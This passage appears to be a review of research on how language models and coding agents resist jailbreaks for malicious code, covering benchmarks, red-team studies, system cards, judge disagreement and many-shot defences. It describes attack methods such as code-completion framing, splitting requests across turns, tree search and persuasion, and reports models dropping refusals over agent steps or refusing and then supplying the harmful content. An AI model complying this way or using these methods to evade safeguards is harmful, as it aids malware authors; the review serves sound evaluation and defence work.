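Chen and colleagues also conclude that refusals become rarer as the input gets longer, but their figures don't establish this. For completion, they report 66% for prompts under 500 tokens, 24% for those between 500 and 1,000, and smaller figures for longer prompts. The figures for each task add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all refusals rather than refusal rates. Short prompts would then account for most refusals because most prompts were short. For translation, they report that prompts of 1,500 to 2,000 tokens made up 12% of the total. If the figures are shares of refusals, these prompts accounted for 22% of the refusals, nearly twice their share of the prompts.

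RMCBench shows that models from 2023 and early 2024 seldom refused to finish or translate malicious code, but its results can't establish how much of the low refusal rate was due to the code format.

### The same operation in words and in code

Second-hand accounts of RedCode, another 2024 benchmark, differ on whether models refuse risky operations more often when the operations are expressed in code or in words. The original paper contains two experiments, and their results also differ on this question.

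The larger benchmark, *RedCode* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024), asked coding agents to carry out risky operations, such as deleting an important system file, inside an isolated test environment. A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run programs and edit files. The researchers presented each operation as code to run, a short English summary, and a detailed English description, which gives the matched comparison that RMCBench lacks. They then used a script, rather than another model's judgment, to check whether the operation had taken place.

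The agents refused code more often than English. For an agent built on GPT-3.5, with 750 Python cases in each format, the results were:

| Format | Refused | Operation succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.1% | 79.3% |
| Short English summary | 10.0% | 69.1% |
| Detailed English description | 5.3% | 88.4% |

Guo and colleagues also report that GPT-4 refuses requests written in English less often than requests written as code. They suggest that an English request seems less risky because the agent has to interpret it before anything can happen. In other words, the agent can see the dangerous command in code, but with an English request it has to notice the danger in a program it is about to write.

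Detailed English descriptions succeeded more often than code samples, but English summaries did not, so the paper's claim that English requests succeed more often is only partly true. The GPT-3.5 agent refused fewer summaries than code samples, yet it completed fewer of the operations when given summaries. Writing a program from a summary gives an agent more chances to make a mistake.

Many of these operations have little to do with misuse. Nine of the 25 scenarios involve ordinary bugs, such as a program that fails to handle unexpected input, and agents rarely refused those. The experiment mostly measures whether an agent is careful with the computer it runs on. A model could be careful in that way and still agree to write malware, or be careless and refuse to write it.

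For the smaller experiment, Guo and colleagues wrote 160 prompts asking for malware, each containing the first line of a Python function and a description of the harmful program it should become. GPT-4 refused 13.8% of them and GPT-4o refused 19.4%, but GPT-3.5 refused 87.5% and Claude Opus 98.9%. They conclude that most models have low refusal rates for prompts in this format, even though they reject requests for malware in plain English. The evidence about plain-English requests comes from earlier benchmarks with different requests, not from English versions of the same 160 prompts, so the experiment can't show how much the format mattered.

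Models that rarely refused did not necessarily write effective malware. Guo and colleagues submitted the programs to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products, and it flagged 4.4% of those written by GPT-4. That figure may understate the harm, since antivirus products can miss programs they haven't encountered before.

RedCode shows that models do not always refuse less when a request contains code. When a model is asked to run code, the code can make the danger easier to see. The claim that models refuse less is better supported when they have to write or finish the code, though neither RMCBench nor RedCode tests it with matched requests. This pattern also fits the earlier finding that the instructions around a piece of code can matter more than the code itself.

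### Agents that start from existing files

In *Breaking the Code*, Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested agents on JAWS-Bench, a benchmark with three kinds of task. In 182 tasks, the agent has an empty folder and a written request for malicious software. In another 100, the folder holds one malicious file with a part missing. In the remaining 180, it holds a malicious project of several files with the body of one function missing.

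A judge model assessed whether the agent had complied and whether the result was harmful. Other tools then checked the harmful programs for syntax errors and tested whether they ran to the end without failing. The table gives the attack success rate, followed in brackets by the share of all tasks that produced a harmful program that ran.

| Model | Empty folder | One file | Several files |
|---|---|---|---|
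| GPT-4.1 | 32% (19%) | 88% (7%) | 91% (44%) |
| o1 | 23% (10%) | 53% (4%) | 61% (17%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78% (42%) | 84% (3%) | 88% (41%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 49% (34%) | 94% (8%) | 87% (43%) |
| Mistral Large | 74% (41%) | 55% (4%) | 73% (23%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% (23%) | 53% (0%) | 45% (20%) |
| Average of these six | 54% (28%) | 71% (4%) | 74% (31%) |

The paper reports an average of 58% for the empty folder, but that average includes a seventh model that is missing from the other two. Using the same six models for all three averages makes the rise from the empty folder slightly larger.

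The models that were most cautious with written requests changed the most when they had code to finish. GPT-4.1's success rate nearly tripled, and o1's more than doubled. Saha and colleagues think that existing code makes the request look like ordinary completion work. The success rates of Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-70B fell in the single-file setting, apparently because these models were worse at editing the file. Across all models, the agent never inserted its code properly in about 11% of single-file runs. The judge was instructed to count a file with the gap still in it as a refusal, so some recorded refusals were failed edits.

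The scoring also makes success easier when there is a file to finish. An agent that starts with an empty folder has to produce a harmful program, but when files already exist, the judge counts any completion as harmful because it finishes a malicious program, even if the added lines are harmless by themselves. RMCBench used the same rule. It is reasonable for judging whether a model helped, but it means that the successes counted in the 54% and 71% scores don't represent equal amounts of help.

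By contrast, the share of tasks that produced a running program was 28% with an empty folder, 4% with one file and 31% with several, so on average the extra code added very little. For GPT-4.1, however, the share rose from 19% to 44%. A program can also run without errors and still not do what its author wanted. The researchers restricted network access, so some programs that failed in the test might work elsewhere.

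JAWS-Bench is partly built from RMCBench. Its 182 written requests are RMCBench's text requests without the jailbreaks, and its single-file tasks are RMCBench's completion tasks. Its results therefore show that the earlier pattern persists in newer models, but any flaw in the original requests would affect them too. Avoiding openly malicious words again raised average success substantially, from 45% to 71%. For o1, one table in the paper shows a rise from 19% to 65%, while another shows a rise from 19% to 26%. Only the smaller rise is consistent with o1's overall rate of 23%.

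Saha and colleagues also gave the openly worded requests to the same models without the agent software. Success rates were higher with the software for six of the seven models, and the average increase across all seven was a factor of 1.6. One possible explanation, based on the logs, is that the software ran unattended and prompted the model to continue when it stopped, and some models abandoned an initial refusal during the later steps. The exception was GPT-4.1, whose success rate fell from 34% without the software to 15% with it, partly because it kept responding with clarifying questions when no user was present to answer them.

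RedCode also found that GPT-3.5's refusal rate on the malware prompts fell from 87.5% to 30.6% when it worked as an agent that could test and revise its code, although Claude Opus still refused 96.9% of them. Apparently, a model that refuses in a single reply won't necessarily keep refusing over many steps, though some models do.

The coding-assistant results described earlier are consistent with these findings. In GitHub Copilot, Kumar and Maple's requests almost always failed in chat but succeeded during a longer coding project. In 2024, *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools* had already found an earlier generation of tools highly vulnerable.

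### Requests spread over a conversation

A user can also divide a task into parts that look harmless. Someone who wants the oven program might ask how to set a timer, then how to read a temperature sensor, and then how to combine them. None of these questions mentions cake, and people who bake bread ask them too.

Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025), in *MoCHA*, built a benchmark of malicious-code requests. They began with 387 short phrases describing malicious software in 13 categories and used language models to expand them into about 10,000 prompts. Some are single requests, some add a jailbreak, and 3,601 are conversations of up to five turns in which the malicious purpose gradually becomes clearer. Each turn has a label, on a four-step scale from benign to malicious, for how suspicious the conversation has become by that point.

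Commercial models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had average refusal rates of 13.0% to 54.5%, and open models had rates of 2.5% to 49.0%. These averages cover two test sets of 200 prompts, one of which contains only a category that the researchers had kept out of their training data. Because the prompts mix plain requests, jailbreaks and conversations, it is hard to tell from the averages which of these caused the failures. Young and Moody, in their review of such benchmarks, describe the conversations as especially effective. The largest gap they cite is 54.1 percentage points, for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

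The right refusal rate is harder to determine. A model that refused the question about the oven timer would be wrong, and the harm such mistakes do to legitimate security work is a separate problem. Zhou and colleagues argue that a model should step in only once the malicious purpose is evident. Their labels could be used to test this, but a single refusal rate for the whole benchmark doesn't show whether a model stops at the right moment or too early.

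The quality of the prompts also depends heavily on the models that wrote them. An automatic filter for malicious intent removed only one of the original requests. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of high quality, but a lenient filter would have given the same result. Their manual check of more than 100 requests and every prompt in the two test sets is more reassuring.

MoCHA's prompts are mainly requests in ordinary language, so it doesn't test code framing. It is relevant because it isolates the problem of judging a request by everything that came before it, which JAWS-Bench and the Copilot experiments combine with code. A model faces this problem in a long project, where the individual request may reveal very little.

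### Working software and knowledge

Many benchmarks mix requests for working software, such as the oven program, with requests for knowledge, such as an explanation of how the oven bakes a cake. They report one refusal rate for the mixture.

Young and Moody (2026), in *Code as a Weapon*, separated requests for executable software from requests for knowledge. They collected 6,675 prompts from eight existing sets, including RMCBench and RedCode, and had five language models from different companies label each one. The majority label was software for 4,748 prompts and knowledge for 1,923. The study did not test which requests models refuse.

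To measure how well the five judges agreed, Young and Moody used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judges' kappa was 0.767, which researchers conventionally call substantial agreement. At least four of the five judges agreed on 95% of the prompts.

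Young and Moody had previously labelled 3,133 of the prompts using five different judges. The old and new majority labels matched for 94.45% of these prompts. Young and Moody argue that the distinction must therefore be a real property of the requests and not a quirk of particular judges. The result shows that different language models make this distinction in nearly the same way. People might still make it differently, since models trained on similar text can share mistakes.

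Researchers differ on which prompts they count as code requests. Of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, Young and Moody count 129 as requests for executable code, while Zhou and colleagues list only 36 code samples.

The distinction between requests for harmful knowledge and requests for code matters most if models treat them differently, and the direct evidence for that is unpublished. In their review, Young and Moody cite their own unpublished tests of thirteen coding models, which refused nearly all requests for harmful knowledge but fewer of the matching requests for code. The gap in refusal rates ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points across models. Until the tests are published, nobody else can check how closely the requests matched or how the researchers identified refusals.

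If a gap of that kind exists, a model can look much safer on one benchmark than on another just because the two contain different mixes of prompts. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests for knowledge and 50% of requests for software. It would refuse about 84% of the prompts in AdvBench, using Young and Moody's count and treating all the other prompts as requests for knowledge. It would refuse about 50% of those in RMCBench, where their judges classed more than 99% of the prompts as requests for software.

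### Why the refusal rates don't line up

Young and Moody's review covers thirteen sets of prompts, including the four benchmarks above. The sets range from 100 to 12,662 prompts, and they differ in how researchers wrote the requests, which kinds of malware they include and what counts as a refusal. Young and Moody conclude that refusal rates from different sets are not comparable and decline to average them.

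GPT-4.1's results differed widely between benchmarks. It complied with 33% of the written requests in JAWS-Bench but refused only 0.5% of the requests in CIRCLE, another of the thirteen sets. CIRCLE asks models to run programs that use up a computer's memory, processing time or disk space, and half of its requests have a plausible innocent purpose. A model may reasonably refuse requests for spyware more often than requests that could slow down the machine it is using.

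RMCBench and RedCode both include unfinished malicious programs for models to complete, but their results are similar only for GPT-4. It refused 13% of RMCBench's completion tasks and 13.8% of RedCode's malware prompts, while GPT-3.5 refused 4% of the former and 87.5% of the latter. The two teams may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and RedCode's prompts state the harmful purpose in detail, but neither explains why GPT-4's refusal rate was nearly the same on both.

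The review found that none of the thirteen sets reports a measure of agreement between labellers, such as Fleiss' kappa, for its refusal labels, so readers can't tell how often independent judges would have agreed on whether a response was a refusal. Some researchers labelled the material themselves, while others used automatic tools or a judge model.

Some researchers have checked the automated labels against human judgment. For RMCBench, two of the researchers reviewed 269 responses that GPT-4 had labelled. GPT-4 had identified all 60 refusals but had also labelled five other responses as refusals, which would make the published refusal rates slightly too high. Saha and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts with human labels for 100 outputs and found three differences. In MalwareBench, a set of 3,520 prompts that Young and Moody also review, GPT-4o agreed with expert labels only about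 80% of the time, but its task was harder because it also had to grade the quality of the code.

Reporting kappa would help, but it can mislead when nearly all responses fall into one category. Suppose two judges agree on 98% of responses. If each judge labels half the responses as refusals, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.96. If each labels only 1% as refusals, chance agreement is 98.02% and kappa is about −0.01, which looks like complete failure even though the judges agree just as often.

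Young and Moody had this problem with their own labels. In four of the eight sets, more than 99% of the prompts were requests for software, and kappa fell to about zero or slightly below even though the judges agreed on most prompts. They therefore report the plain rate of agreement for those sets. Refusal labels would also need the plain rate for models that refuse almost everything, such as Claude Opus on RedCode's malware prompts, or almost nothing, such as GPT-3.5, which refused none of RMCBench's 91 translation tasks.

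## How robust current models are, and how far the numbers can be trusted

The malicious-code benchmarks mostly tested models that developers have since replaced. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence tested three newer Anthropic models: Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

Franco started from 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, such as fraud, cybersecurity and privacy. Franco used an open-weight model without refusals to write the attack prompts, and a scoring model to flag responses that looked harmful. Five judge models from five companies then reviewed the flagged responses. Franco counted an attack as successful only when at least four judges classified the response as harmful.

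Some of the attacks applied the same transformation to every request. Franco used six of these, including encodings, role play and few-shot priming. Other attacks were adaptive and revised the prompt after each refusal. In iterative refinement, the attacker model reads the refusal and tries again. In tree search, it develops several versions at once and drops the weak ones. One-shot persuasion falls between the two kinds, because the attacker model rewrites each request individually but never sees a response.

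| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six fixed transformations, pooled | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

A dash means Franco did not run the attack. The figures for iterative refinement cover only 38 of the 55 subcategories for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.

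### What the near-zero rates cover

The six fixed transformations produced 80 successes in 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8, and 17 in the same number on Fable 5. Franco pooled the results, so few-shot priming, one of the six, has no separate success rate, but the totals limit how high it could be. The number of attempts is exactly six times the number of requests, so each transformation was presumably tried 7,826 times. Even if few-shot priming had produced every success, its rate would be 1.0% on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. In 2023, Wei, Wang and colleagues succeeded on most requests to GPT-4 with twenty demonstrations.

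A near-zero rate of harmful responses to few-shot prompts is little evidence of how a model will respond to many-shot prompts. Claude 2.0 almost never gave harmful responses after eight demonstrations, but often did after 205. A model with a near-zero few-shot rate may no longer have the weakness, or may need more examples to show it. Franco did not run a many-shot attack, or one that presented the request as code to complete.

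The comparison between fixed and adaptive attacks also needs an adjustment, because one attempt with a fixed transformation is a single prompt, while one attempt at tree search is a whole search that can involve many. On Opus 4.8, tree search succeeded 50 times as often per attempt (8.52% against 0.17%). Counted by request, the six transformations together succeeded on at most 80 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.0%, so tree search was at least eight times as effective. For Fable 5, the same adjustment lowers the ratio from about 140 to at least 23. These gaps are still large and support Franco's conclusion that well-known obfuscations no longer work on their own against these models.

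### Older attacks on the models of 2025

Liang and colleagues reported far higher success rates when they compared their code-based attack with ten older methods on eight models released up to 2025. All their percentages are multiples of two, as they would be with 50 AdvBench requests per model. The table shows three of the methods. PAIR, the iterative refinement method that Franco used, works in ordinary language.

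| Model | CodeAttack (fixed) | PAIR (adaptive) | Liang and colleagues' attack (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 32% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 18% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 6% | 18% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 0% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 72% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62% | 40% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44% | 90% | 98% |
| Average | 28% | 34% | 96% |

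CodeAttack's most successful version had an average success rate of 78% on 2024 models. On newer models it averages 28%, with the lowest rates on GPT-5 chat and Claude Sonnet 4. The two averages come from different models and test conditions, but the simplest explanation for the drop is that developers have trained newer models to resist this attack pattern or similar ones.

Resistance to one old code attack doesn't seem to extend to code in general. Liang and colleagues also reran another fixed template that uses code, and it scored 85% on average, with 94% on GPT-5 chat and 70% on Claude Sonnet 4. A low score for one old code attack is therefore poor evidence that a model resists code framing.

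The two studies' rates of 96% and 0.17% don't contradict each other, because none of Franco's six transformations presents the request as code to complete, and Liang and colleagues tested none of the 2026 models. The studies roughly agree where they overlap. Franco found that encodings and ciphers almost never worked, and a fixed cipher attack scored 0% on both Claude models in the reruns.

For iterative refinement, PAIR scored 0% on Claude Sonnet 4 and 4% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Franco's figures for the newer Claude models were 7.66% and 4.70%. The higher figures may not mean that the newer models are easier to attack, which would be strange. Zero successes in 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%, and Franco also used different requests and judges, and perhaps allowed more attempts.

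The most informative experiment for code framing would be an adaptive code-based attack on the 2026 models, but neither study tried one. Kumar and Maple's results in GitHub Copilot are a reason not to assume that it would fail.

### How much feedback adds

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks decisively beat static ones. That is true of the methods in the study, but feedback from the target model may not be the main reason the adaptive ones did better.

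In Liang and colleagues' comparison, the six methods they class as template-based had an average success rate of about 50%, while the four older automated methods averaged 30%. Their own attack succeeded on 75.5% of requests with its first prompt, before any feedback, and up to four revisions added 21 percentage points. Similarly, just over half of the recorded successes against Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Franco's tree search came at the first step.

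Much of the advantage of "adaptive" attacks may come from writing a new prompt for each request. Developers can train a model to recognise a fixed template, but there is no single template to recognise when the wording changes every time. The clearest evidence comes from Fable 5.1. One-shot persuasion, which uses no feedback, succeeded on 7.63% of requests, close to the 8.75% for tree search. Feedback or extra attempts still seem to matter for the other two models, since tree search succeeded almost three times as often as persuasion on Opus 4.8 and twelve times as often on Fable 5.

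The same reasoning applies to demonstrations. A fixed set of examples is a template, and if it fails, examples chosen for a particular target may still work. Zheng and colleagues' optimised demonstrations, for instance, worked on a model that resisted plain ones.

### What developers and outside testers report

Developers now publish robustness results when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate tests for fixed and adaptive attacks, both run without the filters that protect the model in production.

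The fixed test uses prompts that attacker models wrote to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that these earlier GPT models therefore do badly on it almost by design, so the gap between old and new models overstates the progress. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar attacks.

In the adaptive test, attackers respond to the model over several turns. With a budget of $n$ attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the pass rate would be

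$$(1-p)^n.$$

If each attack attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a model would withstand one attempt 99% of the time, but it would withstand 100 attempts in a row only 37% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much easier to get answered than others. The calculation still shows why a success rate means little unless one knows how many attempts the attacker had.

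OpenAI found Astra more robust than its predecessors on both tests. In a separate account of the model's development, OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI measured robustness by estimating the dollar cost of finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as cyber attacks. Its software automatically combined known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one in this way would cost more than $14,000. The cost was under $300 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

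GPT-5.6 Sol did well on this measure even though it refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's tests. FAR.AI was testing safeguards as a whole, which can include filters and monitors, while OpenAI's figure appears in a discussion of the model's own refusals. FAR.AI also doesn't count a technique that works on 70% of requests as universal, so a model could fail often and still have no universal jailbreak. FAR.AI notes that its estimates assume a low-effort attacker, and that for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold.

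Two kinds of test gave opposite impressions of the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that screen conversations for cybersecurity misuse. An outside partner tried harmful single-message requests with 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none. The UK's AI Security Institute, working by hand and with automated tools, found a jailbreak for single-message cyber requests within a few hours. After about two more days, it sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but it could not reliably get the model to complete one.

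Anthropic also tested the model with an automated attacker that had up to 400 turns to complete a short cyber task. The attacker completed 5% of the tasks with Fable 5, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. These figures are a better measure of sustained misuse than the 0% result, because the attacker could keep trying after a refusal.

The results for Fable 5.1 are more mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it was about as robust as Fable 5 against an updated version of the automated cyber attacker. But on ordinary harmful requests, without the production classifiers or a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), 94.67% of its responses were harmless, compared with 96.94% for Fable 5. Adding the system prompt used on Anthropic's own website raised the figure for Fable 5.1 to 99.53%, with no change to the model's weights.

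The security organisation 0DIN counted working jailbreaks instead of measuring a rate. It found 130 for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. Testers lost access to Fable 5 early, so its count is a minimum. The counts also depend on which jailbreaks are in the catalogue, and 0DIN has an interest in showing that scanning finds problems because it offers its own scanning tool.

These tests suggest that several of the best-defended systems have become harder to misuse, especially for cyber attacks. The published totals do not separate out attacks that use demonstrations or code completion, so readers cannot tell whether a developer has dealt with both or only with the jailbreaks that appear most often in public collections.

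### How judges change the rates

Franco's judges reviewed 6,840 flagged responses. The share they labeled harmful ranged from 20.0% for the strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 66.5% for the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro. Franco kept every vote and recounted the successes under different rules. The table combines persuasion and tree search, with 15,652 attempts on each model.

| Judges who must agree | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
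|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust model under every rule. Opus 4.8 has the highest rate when one or two votes are enough, and Fable 5.1 has the highest when the rule requires three or more. The choice of rule matters far more than sampling error. With this many attempts, the 95% margin of error around the 5.76% for Opus 4.8 is only about 0.4 percentage points, but the figure ranges from 1.4% to 10.4% depending on the rule.

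An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges. It reported success rates of 11.5% on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% on Fable 5 for the strongest attack, compared with 8.5% and 5.0% under the current rule. One of the three judges confirmed nearly everything it reviewed, so in practice a response needed only one more vote to count as a success.

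A single judge can be much less reliable. For iterative refinement on Opus 4.8, the five judges upheld only 15.5% of the successes that the scoring model had flagged, so the 333 confirmed successes must have come from about 2,150 flagged ones. With the scoring model alone, Franco would have reported a success rate of 49% instead of 7.7%.

Adaptive attacks are especially prone to this problem, because they keep trying until the scorer reports a success. Franco's version of iterative refinement could send up to 96 prompts per request. Suppose the target never gives a harmful response, and the scorer wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

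$$1 - 0.99^{96} \approx 62\%.$$

A scorer that is right 99% of the time could thus make a perfectly safe model look very unsafe. Liang and colleagues' attack also stops when an evaluator's score passes a threshold, but it makes at most five attempts, and three quarters of the requests needed only one. Repeated scoring could have inflated their 96% figure, but it can't account for most of it.

### Refusals that help and answers that don't

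Judges also disagree because a response can refuse and comply at once. Franco read a random sample of Fable 5.1's responses to persuasion, drawn from those that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with refusing, defensive or educational language and then supplied the substance of what the user wanted. It is as if a cookery assistant said it couldn't provide a cake recipe, then listed the ingredients and oven temperature to avoid.

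Anthropic noticed a similar pattern in its own tests of Fable 5.1. In some responses meant to reduce harm, the model refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. Anthropic graded these responses strictly, and many that it marked as failures actively discouraged the user. A more lenient grader could reasonably have passed some of them, so part of the drop from 96.94% to 94.67% may depend on how strict the grading was.

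Software that searches for refusal phrases would count as safe most responses that open with a refusal but then comply. If a fifth of the 597 confirmed persuasion successes on Fable 5.1 began with a refusal, a method that checked only openings would miss about 120 of them. Such a method can also mistake a refusal for compliance, since Dai and Patel found that Llama agreed to help and then declined.

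The compliance rate has the opposite weakness because it counts answers that lack essential details, such as a cake recipe without flour or an oven temperature. Judges looking for harm should reject such answers, but Franco warns that they may give too much credit to fluent responses with little content. People have checked only small samples of the study's judgments, apart from those for the fixed transformations.

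Testing whether an answer works avoids some of this guesswork. In Anthropic's automated cyber test of Fable 5.1, software checks whether the attacker has achieved a specific goal in an isolated environment. Such checks suit tasks with a clear end state but are much harder to apply to advice or explanations.

Even when the standard is working software, someone has to decide how much of the work the model must do. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, reported 11 candidate breaches. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was permitted use and that the other ten consisted of pieces of work that its policy also allows. Four of the ten led to a working exploit, but only with the help of a second model. The number of breaches is therefore 11 if one counts everything the testers reported, four if one counts exploits that the model helped with, and zero if one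 counts only exploits that it produced alone. Anthropic has an interest in the lowest count, although its policy has to allow defensive work.

### Prompts that get no answer

In Franco's study, the models often returned nothing at all. An empty response can't be harmful, but it still counts as an attempt, so the success rate has two parts:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \text{share answered} \times \text{share of answers that are harmful}.$$

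The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, two cooking assistants each receive 1,000 disguised requests for cake recipes. Assistant A answers 400 of them and supplies 40 recipes, while Assistant B answers 900 and supplies 54. A's rate is lower than B's as a share of all requests (4% against 5.4%) but higher as a share of answered requests (10% against 6%).

| Assistant | Answered | Recipes | Share of all requests | Share of answered requests |
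|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 40 | 4.0% | 10.0% |
| B | 900 | 54 | 5.4% | 6.0% |

Assistant A looks more robust when the denominator is all requests, but Assistant B does when it is only the answered ones. The first figure matters more to a company that wants to give out as few cake recipes as possible. The second measures how well an assistant follows its policy when it replies. Neither measures how often Assistant A also ignores people who want soup.

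In Franco's data, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4%, and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Counting only answered attempts leaves the three models in the same order but changes the gaps between them.

| Attack and denominator | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Tree search, answered only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
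| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Persuasion, answered only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears for tree search, but the models remain far apart for persuasion. Franco concludes that Fable 5 seemed more robust to tree search mainly because it answered less often, and that the three models really differ in how well they resist persuasion.

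The second half of that conclusion is stronger than the first. Each model's rate covers only the prompts that model answered, so the three rates describe different sets of prompts. If Fable 5 left the most obviously harmful prompts unanswered, the rest were probably subtler and harder to refuse. Its 9.74% could then be higher or lower than the rate Opus 4.8 would have had on the same prompts. A fairer comparison would use only the prompts that both models answered.

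Franco tested Fable 5.1 months later with a newer attacker model, which further complicates comparisons with it. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rate of every method, and cites a gap of "exactly zero" between the two Fable models for tree search on answered prompts. The study's own figures for that comparison are 9.74% and 12.07%, which weakens the argument. Franco accepts that the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. In Anthropic's tests on ordinary harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 was also somewhat less safe than Fable 5.

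The empty responses also may not have been refusals by the model. A model that declines usually writes a sentence or two, whereas a classifier can block a response before the user sees any of it. Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. In Franco's cybersecurity category, persuasion and tree search succeeded on 0.28% of attempts with Fable 5 and 1.17% with Fable 5.1, compared with 9.24% for Opus 4.8. We would expect this pattern if classifiers were active.

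Franco lists output filters among the production safeguards that the study did not model. If Anthropic's classifiers caused many of the empty responses, the Fable results partly measure those filters and overstate how often the model itself would have refused.

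## Defences and what they cost

A fair test of a defence has to count the harmless requests it blocks as well as the harmful ones. A company could stop its cookery assistant from ever giving out a cake recipe by making it decline every request, but the assistant would then refuse to give soup recipes too. Developers can add defences in training, in the prompt, inside the network, or in separate filters around the model. They can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

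### Training against many-shot prompts

Anthropic measured its models repeatedly during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. As training went on, the power law's height $C$ rose, but its exponent $\alpha$ did not fall. An attacker needed more demonstrations than before, but adding more still helped at the same rate.

Anthropic then fine-tuned a model to give harmless responses to prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations. In tests with up to 30 demonstrations, $C$ rose again and $\alpha$ hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on similar prompts gave the same result in a smaller model, even when these prompts made up half of the training mix. Raising the floor $K$ would limit the attack at any length, but $K$ did not change much either.

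A higher $C$ may be enough for a model with a limited context window, because the attacker runs out of room for demonstrations. Anthropic doubted that this would last, since combining demonstrations with another jailbreak can lower $C$ again. Shortening the window would also help, but it would limit users who want the model to read long documents.

Ackerman and Panickssery got a better result from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by combining two measures. The first, input sanitisation, removes speaker markers from the user's text so that invented exchanges no longer look like real earlier turns. An attacker can respond by making up other labels, so they also fine-tuned the model on long runs of bad demonstrations, half with the standard markers and half with made-up ones. Each run ended with the assistant breaking the pattern, either by refusing a harmful question or by giving a polite answer instead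 of another insult.

The full training set had only about 4,000 examples. It also contained ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, which the model could solve only by learning from examples in the prompt. The table shows the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated appropriate after 48 bad demonstrations (28 for the third set of questions).

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
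|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, first set | 56% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Harmful questions, second set | 71% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Harmful questions, third set | 79% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| Insults | 4% | 27% | 100% | 99% |

Sanitisation looks almost sufficient against harmful questions, but Ackerman and Panickssery suspect this is partly because such a small model could not interpret the made-up labels. A stronger model might interpret them easily. Fine-tuning provided most of the protection against insults.

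Fine-tuning also changed the slope, which Anthropic's training had not. On three of the four test sets, the line became flat or tilted slightly the other way, so extra demonstrations no longer made the bad response more likely. On the first set of harmful questions, the line still sloped downwards. Ackerman and Panickssery projected that the fine-tuned model would start to fail there at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because, by their account, the model's context window is 8,192 tokens. However, Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the projected failure point is well within range.

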